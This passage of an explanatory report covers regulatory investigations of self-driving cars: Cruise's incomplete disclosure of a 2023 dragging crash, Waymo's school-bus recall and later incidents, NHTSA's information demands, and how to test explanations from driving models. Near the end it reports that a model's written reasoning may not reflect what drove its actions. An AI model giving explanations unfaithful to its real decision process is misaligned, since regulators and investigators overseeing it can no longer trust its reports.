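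The dispute with regulators was mostly about what Cruise had told them. Cruise said in a statement that the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. One of the department's reasons was that Cruise had failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. Cruise had tried to show officials a video that included the dragging. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that transmission problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and that Cruise's staff did not mention it.

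This account comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct. The firm found no evidence establishing that Cruise's leaders or employees meant to mislead anyone. In a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith (2024) notes that both Cruise and GM are clients of the firm. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. Smith also notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to the federal regulator.

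The car had recorded the relevant events, so a rule requiring only data recording would not have prevented the dispute. Officials needed the whole recording and someone obliged to tell them what it showed. The law firm's report became public in January 2024, the same month a California judge directed Cruise to file a copy as part of settlement proceedings.

### Waymo's explanation for passing school buses

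In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. A media report had described a Waymo car driving around a school bus, close to children who were getting off, while the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended.

Waymo gave its explanation in a recall notice that it submitted in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With that release, a car that had stopped for a bus could conclude that it was in the way, and drive on. The chain is:

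new prediction method → false finding that the car is blocking the bus → car moves off

Waymo wrote in its notice that the system "reasoned that it should proceed". The notice doesn't mention any written reasoning by the system, so the phrase may only be an engineer's description of the software's logic. The notice describes engineers analysing an increase in such incidents in October and identifying the behaviour, but it doesn't name the method Waymo used to find the cause. The form's separate field for the cause of the defect is blank.

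The timing partly supports the explanation. Waymo deployed the software widely in mid-September, and the first incident it linked to the fault happened on 22 September. But schools had recently reopened after the summer, so cars would have met more stopped buses anyway. A stronger test would replay the same encounters with the old and new prediction methods, leaving everything else unchanged.

Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Later in 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. This suggests that the explanation did not cover every incident or that the fix did not fully work. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements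 and had received no citations since March.

One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing, and the car drove past. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports this exchange as a preliminary finding and leaves the probable cause open. The recorded exchange explains more directly than any heat map could why the car drove on, but it doesn't explain why the software was uncertain about a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight.

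Waymo's original explanation could still be correct for the incidents of autumn 2025. Later incidents may have had other causes, or the fix may have corrected only part of the fault. The number of reports could also have risen because school districts were watching more closely. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA intends to identify the causes of the incidents that followed the fix. Even if the incidents had stopped, that would not have confirmed the explanation, because the November software included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses.

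### Keeping data, explaining it and proving the explanation

A regulator can require a company to keep data, to explain what its vehicle did, or to show that the explanation is correct. NHTSA's dealings with Waymo involve the first two much more than the third.

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that Waymo reported the crash the same day and that the agency opened an investigation five days later. Because the reporting duty is tied to crashes, it can miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause one. NHTSA learned of the first school-bus incident from the media, and Waymo says the recalled fault caused no collisions.

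During an investigation, federal law lets NHTSA demand much more. The agency sent Waymo twelve numbered requests about the school buses in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). For crashes, it requested video from 30 seconds before contact until the vehicle came to rest, and a synchronised reconstruction showing the car's planned paths, the predicted movements of other road users, and their speeds. Waymo can provide only what it has recorded and kept.

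The letter also required Waymo to provide "a brief explanation" of the decision-making behind each collision or possible traffic violation. If the video did not make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had to add views of the perception, planning or other elements that "influenced" the decision. Under another request, Waymo had to describe the failure mechanism and the causal factors. A company that doesn't respond promptly and fully risks fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

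The word "influenced" makes this a demand for a faithful explanation, because Waymo can't select the right views without knowing what affected the decision. Yet none of the twelve requests requires Waymo to show that its selection is correct. NHTSA did ask for every related test, analysis and simulation, including drafts. Those documents might contain such evidence, but NHTSA's engineers would have to find and judge it themselves.

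The public often can't do the same. NHTSA sent Waymo a similar list of questions about the Santa Monica crash, but the answers are blank in the published reply, probably because Waymo or NHTSA withheld them. The public does have the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based on video from a school camera and the car's cameras. The girl got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between two vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 27 kilometres per hour, braked, and hit her near its right headlight. Video can establish all of this, but only Waymo's logs could show when the software first detected the girl or what path it predicted for her.

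### Investigating a model that writes its reasons

If the Tempe car had used a vision-language-action model, its log might have contained a sentence such as "keep lane, cyclist in the next lane". This would be a useful lead, suggesting that the model misjudged where the woman was going, but it would not be the same kind of evidence as the labels. In the experiments with edited reasoning, changing the text barely changed the path in several models, so the sentence alone would not establish why the car kept going.

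To test it, investigators would need to run the model again on the recorded images, first unchanged and then with the woman removed or moved. They would need the exact software version, all of its inputs and, if the model samples its outputs at random, the random seed. NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version involved in each incident, but did not specifically ask for a working copy. Without one, investigators have to rely on the company to run the experiment, as the NTSB relied on Volvo for the braking simulation.

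A replay can still leave the cause uncertain. An investigator can show that removing the woman from the replay changes the path, and that adding her back restores the original one, without learning which of her features the network failed to recognise. After a crash, nobody has a known correct diagnosis to check theirs against. Even when NVIDIA's researchers had applied the disturbances themselves, the model they trained to find root causes was usually wrong.

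The three cases are also a small and unusual sample. They all involve road vehicles in the United States, and they became public because someone died, a regulator intervened or a bystander's report reached the press. In each case, the company that built the system supplied the data about its decisions, and in the Cruise and Waymo cases the company or a consultancy it had hired also supplied the technical explanation. Companies can explain a fault more easily when it follows from a rule they wrote, such as discarding old positions or pulling over after a side collision. An end-to-end network may have no such rule, so these investigations are weak evidence that the same methods would work for one.
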